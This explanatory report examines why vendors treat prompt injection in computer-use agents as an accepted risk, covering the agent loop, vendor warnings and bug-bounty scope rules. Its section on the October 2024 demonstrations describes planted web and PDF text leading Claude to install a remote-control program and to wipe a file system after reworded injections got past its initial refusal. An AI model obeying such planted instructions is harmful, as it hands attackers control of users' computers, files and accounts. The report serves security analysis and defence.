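# Why AI vendors treat prompt injection in computer-use agents as an accepted risk

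## What is prompt injection in a computer-use agent, and what is in dispute?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer for its user. It reads the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types, and many also run commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling the computer. Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a language model, such as the one inside an agent, follow the attacker's instructions. Sometimes the attacker is the user, who words a request so that a chatbot gives an answer it should have withheld. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) lists tricks of this sort, some of them "absurdly obvious". Agents also face indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker, without talking to the model directly, plants the text in something the agent will read while it works, such as a web page, an email or a PDF.

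Because the agent can launch programs, text planted by an attacker can lead it to run the attacker's software on the user's computer. When ordinary software allows this, its maker normally issues a fix. Makers of computer-use agents have often pointed to a warning in their documentation instead, and security researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

### How the agent works

The AI company Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024, announcing it in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The software developer Simon Willison tried it the same day and described the arrangement in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), under the heading "You provide the computer". Anthropic ran the model, while the customer supplied the machine, sent the model screenshots and carried out the commands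 it returned.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current documentation, describes the cycle. A developer's program sends the model the user's request, for instance to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, along with a list of available actions. The August 2026 version has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking the left mouse button and typing. The model replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the model replies with the next action. This "agent loop", as Anthropic calls it, repeats without user input until the model replies without an action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Claude typically also has a tool for running terminal commands, which lets it do most of what a person at the keyboard could do.

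The model sees the screen as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares to a flipbook, and it can miss a notification that appears briefly between two of them. Newer versions can also return several actions in one reply. Because a single reply may complete a consequential step, Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action.

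*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection in agents that work from screenshots alone, sets the loop out formally. At step t the model π receives a prompt p, a history hₜ and the current screenshot xₜ, and it returns an action:

aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

The prompt p contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The history hₜ contains each earlier screenshot and the action that followed it. An attacker who controls part of a web page can change only the current screenshot, xₜ. The attack succeeds if, with p and hₜ unchanged, the altered screenshot makes the model return the action the attacker wanted.

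The same model interprets both the user's request, which arrives in p, and the stranger's words, which arrive in xₜ. A developer can label xₜ as a screenshot, but nothing outside the model forces it to treat words in the image as information about the page rather than as an order. The screenshot also joins the history at the next step, so the planted words stay among the model's inputs until the developer's program drops that screenshot.

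An injection can work without readable text. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes a small image patch, trained on screenshots, that steers an agent without containing any explicit sentence. The attacker also does not need to control the whole page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition whose organisers worked with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta to build 41 scenarios. In the eight that concerned computer use, the organisers put the injections in sidebars, advertisements and other places that an outsider might control. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final message to the user. This standard is demanding but realistic, because many users will read little besides the final message.

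### Some terms from computer security

The terms in this dispute come from ordinary software security. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in a system and in the procedures and controls around it. Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. For example, a malicious photo could install spyware when someone opens it in an old image viewer.

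A threat model is a maker's statement of which attackers and attacks a product should withstand. The maker of a bicycle lock might promise that it will resist bolt cutters but not power tools. A security boundary is a separation that the maker commits to enforcing and repairing. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains "with different levels of trust". A web browser enforces one when it stops a site in one tab from reading another site's data. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, depends on such a boundary.

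A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, the identifier lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue and coordinate their work on it.

These classifications affect how Microsoft handles a reported flaw in Windows. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, its default is to leave the flaw for a later version of Windows, even if the report is accurate. Microsoft treats a component as a security boundary only if it has named it as one.

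### The demonstrations of October 2024

In *ZombAIs*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes testing whether a web page could make Claude install malware. Rehberger set up a command-and-control server, which criminals use to control computers they have taken over, and a program that would connect a victim's computer to it. Rehberger then put a request on a web page and had Claude visit the page.

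The first attempts failed because Claude refused to fetch a file from an untrusted address. A simpler page with one sentence of plain English worked. Claude downloaded the program, searched for it when it was not in the expected folder, changed its permissions so it could run, and started it. A new connection appeared on Rehberger's server, and he could now type commands on the computer Claude was operating.

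The attack exploited no programming error. Rehberger came up with the simpler page by thinking about how criminals trick ordinary people. The agent then completed the attack by getting past small obstacles on its own, an ability that accounts for most of its usefulness.

Rehberger presented the result as an educational demonstration of "a fundamental design problem" in current AI agents generally, and credited Anthropic with being open about it. His account mentions no exchange with Anthropic, no patch and no CVE. Anthropic's documentation at the time, *Computer use (beta)*, had already warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands on web pages or in images against the user's wishes, and had advised developers to isolate it. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, published on 25 October, thought the news should surprise nobody who had paid attention, but still found it "somewhat jarring" how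 little effort the attack took.

A day before that note, Jason Martin (2024) reported a different outcome in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, written for HiddenLayer, which sells software for detecting such attacks. Martin asked Claude, as an employee might, to open a PDF of set-up instructions and follow them. Planted text in the PDF called for deleting every file on the system. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. After Martin reworked the planted text and repeated the request, Claude wiped the file system. Martin relates this to what security professionals call a "confused deputy", a program that holds someone's authority and lets an outsider misuse it. Here, that authority was the user's right to change and delete files.

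Both researchers attacked their own machines, and neither measured how often such an attack would work. Their demonstrations show that it could work on the 2024 version of Claude. In both cases, the model's own caution stopped the early attempts, but some rewording got past it. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist injections and added programs called classifiers that scan screenshots for planted instructions, but it has kept the warning.

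Martin's test also shows how isolation can limit damage. Martin ran the agent in the container that Anthropic supplied, a sealed-off environment that a user can delete and rebuild, so the wiped files were expendable, unlike those on a personal laptop. But a container can still hold valuable data. The start-up command that Willison published on launch day passes the customer's API key, the credential for a paid Anthropic account, into the container.

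### Two readings of the same event

Nobody in this argument denies that Claude ran the program. They differ over what to call that, and over what the maker owes afterwards.

One reading judges the attack by its outcome. A stranger's software ran on a computer whose owner had not asked for it, so this is remote code execution, and the maker should repair the product or withdraw the part that allows it. Standard definitions give this reading considerable support. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase, so a "design problem" can also be a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses wording from MITRE, the organisation behind the CVE rules, under which the remedy may be a code change or even the complete removal of a function.

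On the other reading, the tool should be judged by what Anthropic promised. Anthropic released it unfinished and described it as "slow and often error-prone". It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally reach 70 to 75%. Anthropic also told developers in advance that planted text could steer it, and the user then chose to let it run programs. On this view, no promised boundary failed, and the demonstrations confirmed a disclosed property of an experimental product. MITRE's wording gives this view some support too, because it locates a vulnerability in "computational logic (e.g., code)", and nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

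At least one security researcher shares vendors' doubt that every successful prompt injection should go through the usual disclosure process. mbgsec's essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) applauds vendors for running disclosure programmes but objects to reflexively sending each hijacked agent through them. It points out that security teams built different shared mechanisms for different problems, with one for malware samples and another for vulnerabilities. One can accept that and still think somebody has to act on the underlying weakness.

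If a person opens a malicious email attachment, most people would say that the attacker fooled the person, but if the mail program opens it by itself, the program has a vulnerability. A computer-use agent is hard to classify because it is software that acts without the user's click, yet it fails the way a gullible person does. People who see it mainly as software will want a patch, while those who see it mainly as a gullible assistant will want supervision and limits on what it can access.

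Anthropic warned that Claude would sometimes follow a stranger's commands, but the warning does not settle whether this behavior is a vulnerability. VulDB's *Vulnerability*, the working definition of a public vulnerability database, covers cases where someone can use a product in a way it should not allow, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anthropic never suggested that Claude should follow a stranger's commands. The experimental label also applies less widely now. On Anthropic's own service, requests for the August 2026 toolset no longer need a beta marker, though some other cloud platforms still offer computer use only in beta.

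### Who decides on a risk, and who bears it

When a vendor knows of a weakness and ships the product anyway, the weakness is usually called an accepted risk, meaning one that someone decides to bear instead of removing. Formal definitions require more than knowing about the risk. SNIA's *risk acceptance*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association, quotes the international standard ISO Guide 73, which defines the term as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". It adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. OpenSSF's *Risk Acceptance* requires the decision to be clearly documented. It cites ISACA, a professional body for auditors, for the usual reasons to accept a risk, which are that the remedy would cost more than the likely loss or that the risk is within agreed limits.

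Anthropic's launch fits this description fairly well. The company named prompt injection as a concern and publicly explained why it was going ahead. It thought it was better to introduce computer use while its models were still relatively weak, so that it could begin dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". It also promised to keep evaluating its safeguards.

The review requirement matters because tolerating a risk can become a habit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which Rehberger applies sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea to prompt injection. Organisations that relax a safety rule without suffering harm come to regard the relaxed rule as normal, a pattern that observers have partly blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In December 2025, Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it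 had caused headline-grabbing economic harm. A vendor that keeps shipping because nothing terrible has happened yet has stopped reviewing the risk, regardless of what it has written in its documents.

None of these definitions requires the party that accepts a risk to be the one harmed by it. In the simplest cases, they are the same. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk*, a 2011 guide for US agencies, gives the example of an organisation that chooses not to protect its data centres in the north-eastern United States against earthquakes because major ones are rare there. If an earthquake struck, the organisation would lose its own data centre. But NIST also expects organisations to weigh their interests against possible effects on individuals, other organisations and the country, and its *risk response* entry includes risks to outsiders among those an organisation may accept.

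With a computer-use agent, the party that accepts the risk is not always the one that would bear the loss. Anthropic decides whether to release the model and how well to defend it, while a developer decides whether to build a product on it and what kind of machine to run it on. The files, accounts and money at stake may belong to the developer's customer. Anthropic asks developers to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent, which would give those users a say in the decision if they understood what they were agreeing to. The vendor also has something to lose, chiefly its reputation and sales, but in Rehberger's scenario the attacker takes over the user's computer, not Anthropic's.

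NIST has a separate term, risk transfer, for moving responsibility or liability to another organisation, and cautions that a transfer reduces neither the likelihood of the harmful event nor the damage. The same is true of a warning label that only moves responsibility, but one that leads a developer to use an isolated machine does reduce the damage. NIST also observes that organisations usually share a risk with others who are more qualified to deal with it, which is only partly true of computer-use agents. A developer controls the machine and can isolate it, but only the vendor can retrain the model, and a person who buys a finished product from the developer may be unable to do either.

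## What do vendors tell users about the risk?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all name prompt injection in what they publish about their computer-use agents, and Google warns new users of one agent that it could leak their data. These warnings are fairly frank, and they tend to stay after a product loses its early-release label. Anthropic, for example, removed "beta" from one product and left the warning beside it almost unchanged. The vendors differ more in who sees the warning and what they expect that person to do.

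### Anthropic's caution box

On launch day in October 2024, Willison noticed a big red box marked "Caution" in the developer documentation and the instructions for Anthropic's demonstration program. The text opened with "Computer use is a beta feature." Anthropic advised developers to run the agent with minimal privileges in a container or a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and to keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from the model. It also advised them to limit the model's internet access to approved sites and have a person confirm anything with real consequences, such as a payment. The admission about commands on web pages and the request for end users' consent came after these precautions.

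By September 2025 Anthropic had added a paragraph on its model training and classifiers. When a classifier flagged a screenshot, the model would ask the user to confirm before its next action. Anthropic acknowledged that this would not suit products that run unattended, and offered to turn it off for developers who asked. A successful attack would probably go unnoticed longest in those products.

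In the September 2025 version, Anthropic also added a tip for developers to put the username and password in the prompt if Claude needs to log in to something. It noted that logins raise the danger from injection and told developers to read its guide on the subject first. Even so, the tip fits badly with the advice, higher up the same page, to avoid giving the model login details. Anthropic was still giving the tip in November 2026.

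The tool left beta on Anthropic's own service on 19 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. By October, Anthropic had also removed the words "beta feature" from the security section, which now began with "Computer use has unique risks distinct from standard API features". The opening was otherwise close to the old one. Anthropic kept the four precautions, the admission and the consent request, with light edits.

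Anthropic changed its description of how the model responds to a flagged screenshot, and this edit may matter more than the missing label. The 2025 text had the model ask the user for confirmation, while in the 2026 text the flag leads it "to check whether the instruction really came from you" before acting. The model might well check by asking the user, but Anthropic no longer says that it will.

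### Claude on the user's own desktop

Anthropic also sells finished agents to people who will never read developer documentation. In January 2026, it released Cowork, its agent for office work, to Max plan subscribers as a research preview. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that Anthropic left these users much of the responsibility for secure use, and that they could choose which folders and connected services Claude could see. Anthropic told them that agent safety "is still an active area of development in the industry".

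Anthropic also dropped the "research preview" label from its safety guidance for Cowork users. In February 2026, *Using Cowork safely* described Cowork as "a research preview with unique risks". By November, *Use Claude Cowork safely* said only that it had "unique risks", and gave the same two reasons for them, Cowork's agentic nature and its internet access. The later version also explained injection much more fully. It told users that an attack requires Claude to be able to read something from outside the sources the user trusts and, at the same time, to be able to take an action that could hurt the user. Removing either ability makes an attack harder. This advice is useful because it gives people a way to think about settings instead of a general instruction to be careful.

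Cowork runs most of its work in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but computer use is an exception. The feature is still in beta on individual plans, and the user has to switch it on. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." Yet Anthropic tells developers that computer use "requires a sandboxed computing environment". The version for ordinary subscribers therefore lacks the first precaution Anthropic recommends to developers, though subscribers are the least likely to build a sandbox themselves.

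During computer use, Claude asks before it uses each application, Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and a scanner looks for signs of injection. Anthropic describes gaps in these controls. Through an approved app, Claude can change or delete files outside the folders the user has connected. Cowork normally requires permission before Claude permanently deletes a file, but that rule does not cover computer use. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in a browser the user never approved, although Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing that window.

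The safety page ends with a section headed "Your responsibility", where Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. These include purchases, messages, changes to data and anything Claude does through computer use. An action ordered by an attacker is arguably not taken on the user's behalf, and the list does not address that case.

Anthropic's browser extension has followed a similar path. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* introduced it as "an experimental browser extension". By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, only the version in the Chrome browser itself was still in beta, and the extension was available without that label inside Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic calls injection the biggest risk facing such tools and reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded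 in its internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. It adds that "the risk is not zero" and acknowledges that the tests, which combined attack techniques already known to work, are little guide to how the extension would handle a new one.

### OpenAI's previews

OpenAI's first computer-use agent, Operator, used a remote browser instead of the customer's own machine. *Introducing Operator* (2025) called it a research preview and described it as "designed to detect and ignore prompt injections", with a second model that could pause a task if something looked suspicious. The announcement conceded only that "no system is flawless". Much of the protection relied on users, who had to enter passwords and payment details themselves, approve significant actions and watch closely while Operator worked on email or financial sites.

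In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. When a reporter asked how a company could stop such an agent from exposing data, OpenAI declined an interview and pointed to its help page, according to IT Brew's *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT’s agent mode prompts can go awry* (2025). The measures listed there included disconnecting services that a task did not need.

OpenAI was much more direct that October, when it launched the web browser Atlas with an agent mode "in preview". *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) told users that hidden instructions in a web page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites they were logged in to, and that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". It advised users to weigh what they shared, monitor the agent and consider a logged-out mode, in which the agent could not act through their accounts.

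Besides warning users, OpenAI said in the same announcement that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. If those limits held, an attacker could not use the agent to do what Rehberger had done to Claude a year earlier, because the agent could not download and run a program. Data in the user's online accounts remained exposed, and OpenAI relied on advice to users to protect it.

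Willison was unimpressed by the advice because the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". OpenAI's security chief then gave more specific guidance, quoted by Willison, advising people to use logged-out mode where possible and otherwise keep to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison thought logged-out mode "very smart", since it removes what an attacker would want. By December, OpenAI was warning that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*.

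OpenAI discontinued Atlas before it matured, so we don't know what the company would have promised users of a mature version. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026) gave users about 30 days' notice before the browser stopped working on 9 August 2026. Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that Atlas's agentic browsing moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI has been slower to update its safety advice. In November, its *Understanding prompt injections* still suggested using Atlas in logged-out mode to research a holiday.

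OpenAI changed its warning to developers when its computer-use tool left preview. In its earlier beta documentation, preserved in a copy on the note-sharing site HackMD, OpenAI wrote that the model "may be susceptible to exploits and inadvertent mistakes". It discouraged developers from trusting the model with high-stakes tasks or in fully authenticated environments, where the agent is logged in as someone. By mid-2026 the tool was generally available, and in *Computer use* OpenAI accepted such uses on conditions. It told developers to keep a person involved in purchases, logged-in work and anything hard to reverse. It also told them to have the agent ask immediately before installing or running newly downloaded software, and hand over to the user for the last step of changing a password.

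That guide also gave developers paragraphs to paste into an agent's instructions, including an order to stop and tell the user if a page seems to contain an injection. Such an order helps only if the model follows it instead of the attacker's instructions, so it cannot replace a control outside the model. OpenAI recognised this in the October 2026 version of its *Computer use*, which told developers to apply controls in their own software "as well as in the model's instructions".

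The October version is shorter and no longer describes the model as susceptible to exploits. Instead, OpenAI writes that text on a page "cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions". This appears in a list of controls for the developer to apply, so it describes how the finished system should behave, though a hurried reader could take it for a guarantee. The old sentence was clearer about how the model might behave in practice.

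### Google and Microsoft

Google's Antigravity is a code editor with an agent that can run terminal commands and operate a browser. PromptArmor, a security company that sells monitoring of AI products, examined Antigravity's set-up in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. When users first open the program, Google warns them about data exfiltration, the theft of data by sending it elsewhere. Google also invites them to accept recommended settings that let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and when to ask before running a command.

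PromptArmor accepted the recommended settings and showed that an instruction planted on a web page could make the agent send a user's credentials to an attacker. It considered the warning inadequate, partly because Google also promotes a screen for running several agents in the background. Someone using that screen as intended will not be watching most of them. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but anyone who installs the program can see the conflict it describes between the warning and the default settings. PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google, which had already indicated that it knew of such risks.

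Microsoft offers a computer-use tool to developers on its cloud service, Azure. *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* warns of "significant security and privacy risks, including prompt injection attacks" and refers readers to a separate note for the details. Microsoft also explains what it means by a preview, which the other vendors mostly do not. The tool comes without a service-level agreement (a contractual commitment to a standard of service), and Microsoft does not recommend it for production, meaning live business use.

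### The wording side by side

| Product and date | Label | What the vendor admits | What it asks of the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: computer use for developers, October 2024 | Beta | Claude will sometimes follow commands in content against the user's instructions | Isolate the agent, withhold sensitive data, restrict sites, have a person confirm, get end users' consent |
| Anthropic: the same tool, October 2026 | None on its own service | The same | The same |
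| Anthropic: Cowork, February 2026 | Research preview | "Unique risks" from agentic nature and internet access | Withhold sensitive files, keep to trusted sites, watch for suspicious actions |
| Anthropic: Cowork, November 2026 | None on desktop | Chance of an attack "still non-zero" | The same, plus responsibility for all of Claude's actions |
| Anthropic: computer use in Cowork, November 2026 | Beta | No sandbox; safeguards imperfect | Keep it away from financial, legal and medical matters |
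| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Beta in the browser only | "The risk is not zero" | Start with trusted sites, use a separate browser profile |
| OpenAI: Operator, January 2025 | Research preview | "No system is flawless" | Enter passwords personally, approve significant actions, supervise on sensitive sites |
| OpenAI: Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | Preview | Safeguards "will not stop every attack" | Weigh what to share, use logged-out mode, monitor the agent |
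| OpenAI: computer use for developers, earlier documentation | Beta | Model "may be susceptible to exploits" | Avoid high-stakes tasks and fully authenticated environments |
| OpenAI: computer use for developers, October 2026 | None | It "can affect real accounts and data" | Isolate the agent, list permitted sites and actions, confirm consequential steps |
| PromptArmor on Google's Antigravity, first run | Risk disclaimer | Data exfiltration | Accept or change the recommended settings |
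| Microsoft: computer-use tool on Azure | Preview | "Significant security and privacy risks" | Keep it out of production work |

### Who sees the warning

Google shows its notice inside Antigravity, so every new user has the chance to read it. Anthropic's caution box reaches developers, and end users may never learn of it if a developer ignores the request to inform them. OpenAI published its frankest statement about Atlas in a launch announcement. It put a milder one on a help page, where it told users that its efforts "don't eliminate every risk", but people can install the browser without reading either statement.

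Inside the products, users mostly see requests for permission, such as Claude asking to use an application or Operator asking whether to send an email. These requests can stop an attack, but they don't explain the risk. Someone who lets Claude use an email program has agreed to let it read email, but may not know that an email could contain instructions for Claude.

Most of these features are also off until the user turns them on. A developer has to add computer use to a request, a Cowork subscriber has to find a switch in the settings, and Atlas users had to choose agent mode or agree when ChatGPT proposed it. That is a sensible default for something risky, but it controls only whether the agent can act. A separate setting controls how often a person reviews what the agent is doing, and its defaults are looser. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide. Claude's side panel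 in Chrome starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something seems to need the user. Anthropic adds separate classifiers that check incoming content and each action. In both products, though, a model usually decides when to involve a person, and prompt injection works by fooling models.

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" but should watch for odd patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned.

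### What changed when the label came off

Anthropic's developer tool stayed in beta for nearly 22 months. Operator's research preview lasted just under six months, until OpenAI merged the product into ChatGPT. Cowork lost its label within about 10 months of launch. The Chrome extension was still partly in beta after 15 months.

OpenAI said it would bring Operator's abilities into ChatGPT once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale", but it didn't specify what safety standard Operator had to meet. Anthropic announced the end of its computer-use beta in *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* without mentioning prompt injection. The improvements it listed were that Claude could take several actions per turn, finish tasks faster and work with the structure of a web page.

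Anthropic did change the kind of work it encouraged. Its example was an agent that submits claims through an insurer's website, and it quoted a customer in healthcare and insurance whose longest claims workflow had fallen from 32 minutes to 13. It also made computer use eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. But its documentation continued to advise developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data, and the company still strongly advises Cowork users against processing medical information through computer use. These positions are not strictly contradictory. A company can isolate an agent and restrict it to one website in a way that a home user probably will not, and HIPAA eligibility is a commitment about handling health records, not about resisting attackers. Still, a developer who read only the announcement would get a much more favorable impression than one who read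 the security section.

Microsoft's explanation of "preview" helps show why a vendor could drop the label but keep the warnings. The label is mainly about support and reliability, so a vendor can remove it once the product is dependable enough for business use, even if planted text can still mislead the model. None of these vendors, when removing a label, promised to treat every successful injection as a flaw it must fix. OpenAI came closest during a preview, when it said of Atlas that it would "patch any vulnerabilities that we discover". That wording leaves open whether a successful injection counts as a vulnerability.

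OpenAI's mid-2026 guide for developers uses the language of security promises. OpenAI writes that computer use can reach the same sites and forms as a person, and tells developers to "Treat that as a security boundary, not a convenience feature." Microsoft commits to fixing the security boundaries it names in Windows. OpenAI instead leaves developers to build this boundary themselves, using an isolated browser or container and a list of permitted sites, and presumably to fix it too.

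## Which reports do bug-bounty programmes accept and refuse?

A vendor's bug-bounty rules show what it regards as its own problem better than its warnings do, because it pays for reports that meet those rules. The rules suggest that vendors take prompt injection more seriously than some of their out-of-scope rulings imply. Google and OpenAI both offer to pay for reports of attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, but only if the reports meet certain conditions. An attack that lets a stranger run programs on someone's computer can fail those conditions.

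### What 264 vendors publish

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research company, and searched bounty platforms, search engines and each vendor's website for a policy. They found no channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address, at 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

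Companies that build AI models were the most forthcoming. About half of them addressed AI flaws or products, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. About 40% of all vendors in the sample ran programmes that pay for reports. Another 16% accepted reports without paying, which still gives researchers some protection from prosecution.

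The researchers then counted how often the 48 policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table shows seven of the types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a vendor's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
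| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Of the 14 policies that named prompt injection, 10 (71%) accepted reports of it. But roughly 250 of the 264 vendors had published no rule that mentioned the attack by name, so a researcher who hijacked one of their agents could not know in advance whether the vendor would accept a report.

The same attack can also belong in more than one row. When Rehberger got Claude to install a program in 2024, the method was prompt injection, but the result was an outsider's unauthorised control of a computer and access to its data. Vendors were much more consistent about results. In the 32 places where policies described a flaw by the security goal it violated, such as control over who can read data, they accepted it 29 times. Piao and colleagues see this as some support for the view that AI flaws fit existing rules, since a vendor should want to stop a leak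 of user data whatever caused it. The pattern also suggests that researchers may do better to lead with what the attacker obtained than with the words "prompt injection".

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still act on a report of one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 vendors with such policies used outside bounty platforms whose submission forms include categories for AI flaws. A researcher can file a report there but won't know whether it is in scope.

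The study covers only what vendors published, not how they handled the reports they received. The researchers could not see the rules of private programmes or the results of companies' internal testing. Gartner's lists favour established products, so the findings may not hold for small companies. The researchers also counted prompt injection as one type whether the attacker was the user or a stranger, although some vendors treat those two cases in opposite ways.

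### The reasons for saying no

Eight vendors excluded AI reports that showed no real impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five said the results could not be reliably reproduced, four cited low risk, and two said a patch was impossible. These counts cover every type of AI flaw, so they do not show why four policies excluded prompt injection.

A researcher reporting a flaw in a computer-use agent can answer only one of the two most common reasons for refusal with a demonstration. Asana, which makes project-management software, refused bugs with "no measurable security impact", and a researcher can answer that by showing an impact, such as starting a program on a test machine. No demonstration can answer a vendor that considers the behaviour normal, as Skyscanner, a travel search company, did when it described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".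 Applied to an agent, this is the argument that Claude only did what Anthropic had warned it might do.

GitHub comes closest to formally accepting the risk. It wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". GitHub didn't specify who bears that risk, but researchers can at least tell that it considered the problem and made a choice.

OpenAI argued in 2025 that problems with a model's security did not suit a bounty because they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The argument has some merit, since a bounty programme works best when each payment leads to a repair, and retraining a model is slower and less certain than correcting a line of code. But that is an odd reason not to collect reports, because a vendor that can't remove a weakness has a greater need to know how attackers use it.

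Google made a similar distinction. Until October 2025 it handled AI reports under its abuse programme. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google wrote that the loophole in a security vulnerability "requires a fix", whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so the usual response is to leave the feature on and add protections against exploitation at scale. Under these definitions, Google could pay for a report about an agent without agreeing that the agent had a vulnerability.

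### Whose text, and whose account?

Google pays for reports of prompt injection that targets a user, but not when the user is the attacker. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in *How we're securing the AI frontier* on 6 October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks and direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing. Piao and colleagues quote Google as refusing jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing every one may be infeasible.

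Google's programme accepts reports of indirect injection if it leads to an unauthorised action or the theft of data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that makes a model summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. According to heise's *Google*, qualifying bugs also include injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or a connected product.

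Google's payments depend on the harm and the product. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for the same attack on a standard product. The maximum for stealing sensitive data was $15,000 for flagship and standard products and $10,000 for others. The ceiling for particularly dangerous exploits was $30,000, according to heise.

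Google does pay these large rewards. Outside researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI findings before the launch. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports about AI and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 a report. If the $430,000 includes the rewards from that event, researchers who submitted reports outside it had earned very little. All of Google's reward programmes together paid out more than $17 million in 2025.

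Google's distinction between direct and indirect injection makes sense as a security rule. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session may obtain something they should not have, but has not broken into anyone else's account. An indirect injection harms someone other than the attacker. Indirect injection also matters most for computer-use agents, so excluding direct injection does little to explain why Google or anyone else would reject reports about agents.

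Other vendors pay about as much for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Of the 33 programmes in the 2025 study with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale for both. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

### OpenAI's second programme

In August 2025, OpenAI was one of eight vendors that sent AI reports to a separate channel with no reward. Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that listed third-party prompt injection first among its eligible risks. To qualify, an attacker's text must take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, and the attack must work at least half the time. The products covered include OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT agent.

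Researchers can also report other harmful actions by an agent if they show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological threats. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for remediation steps retains OpenAI's old objection about fixability, but that objection no longer applies to agent hijacking.

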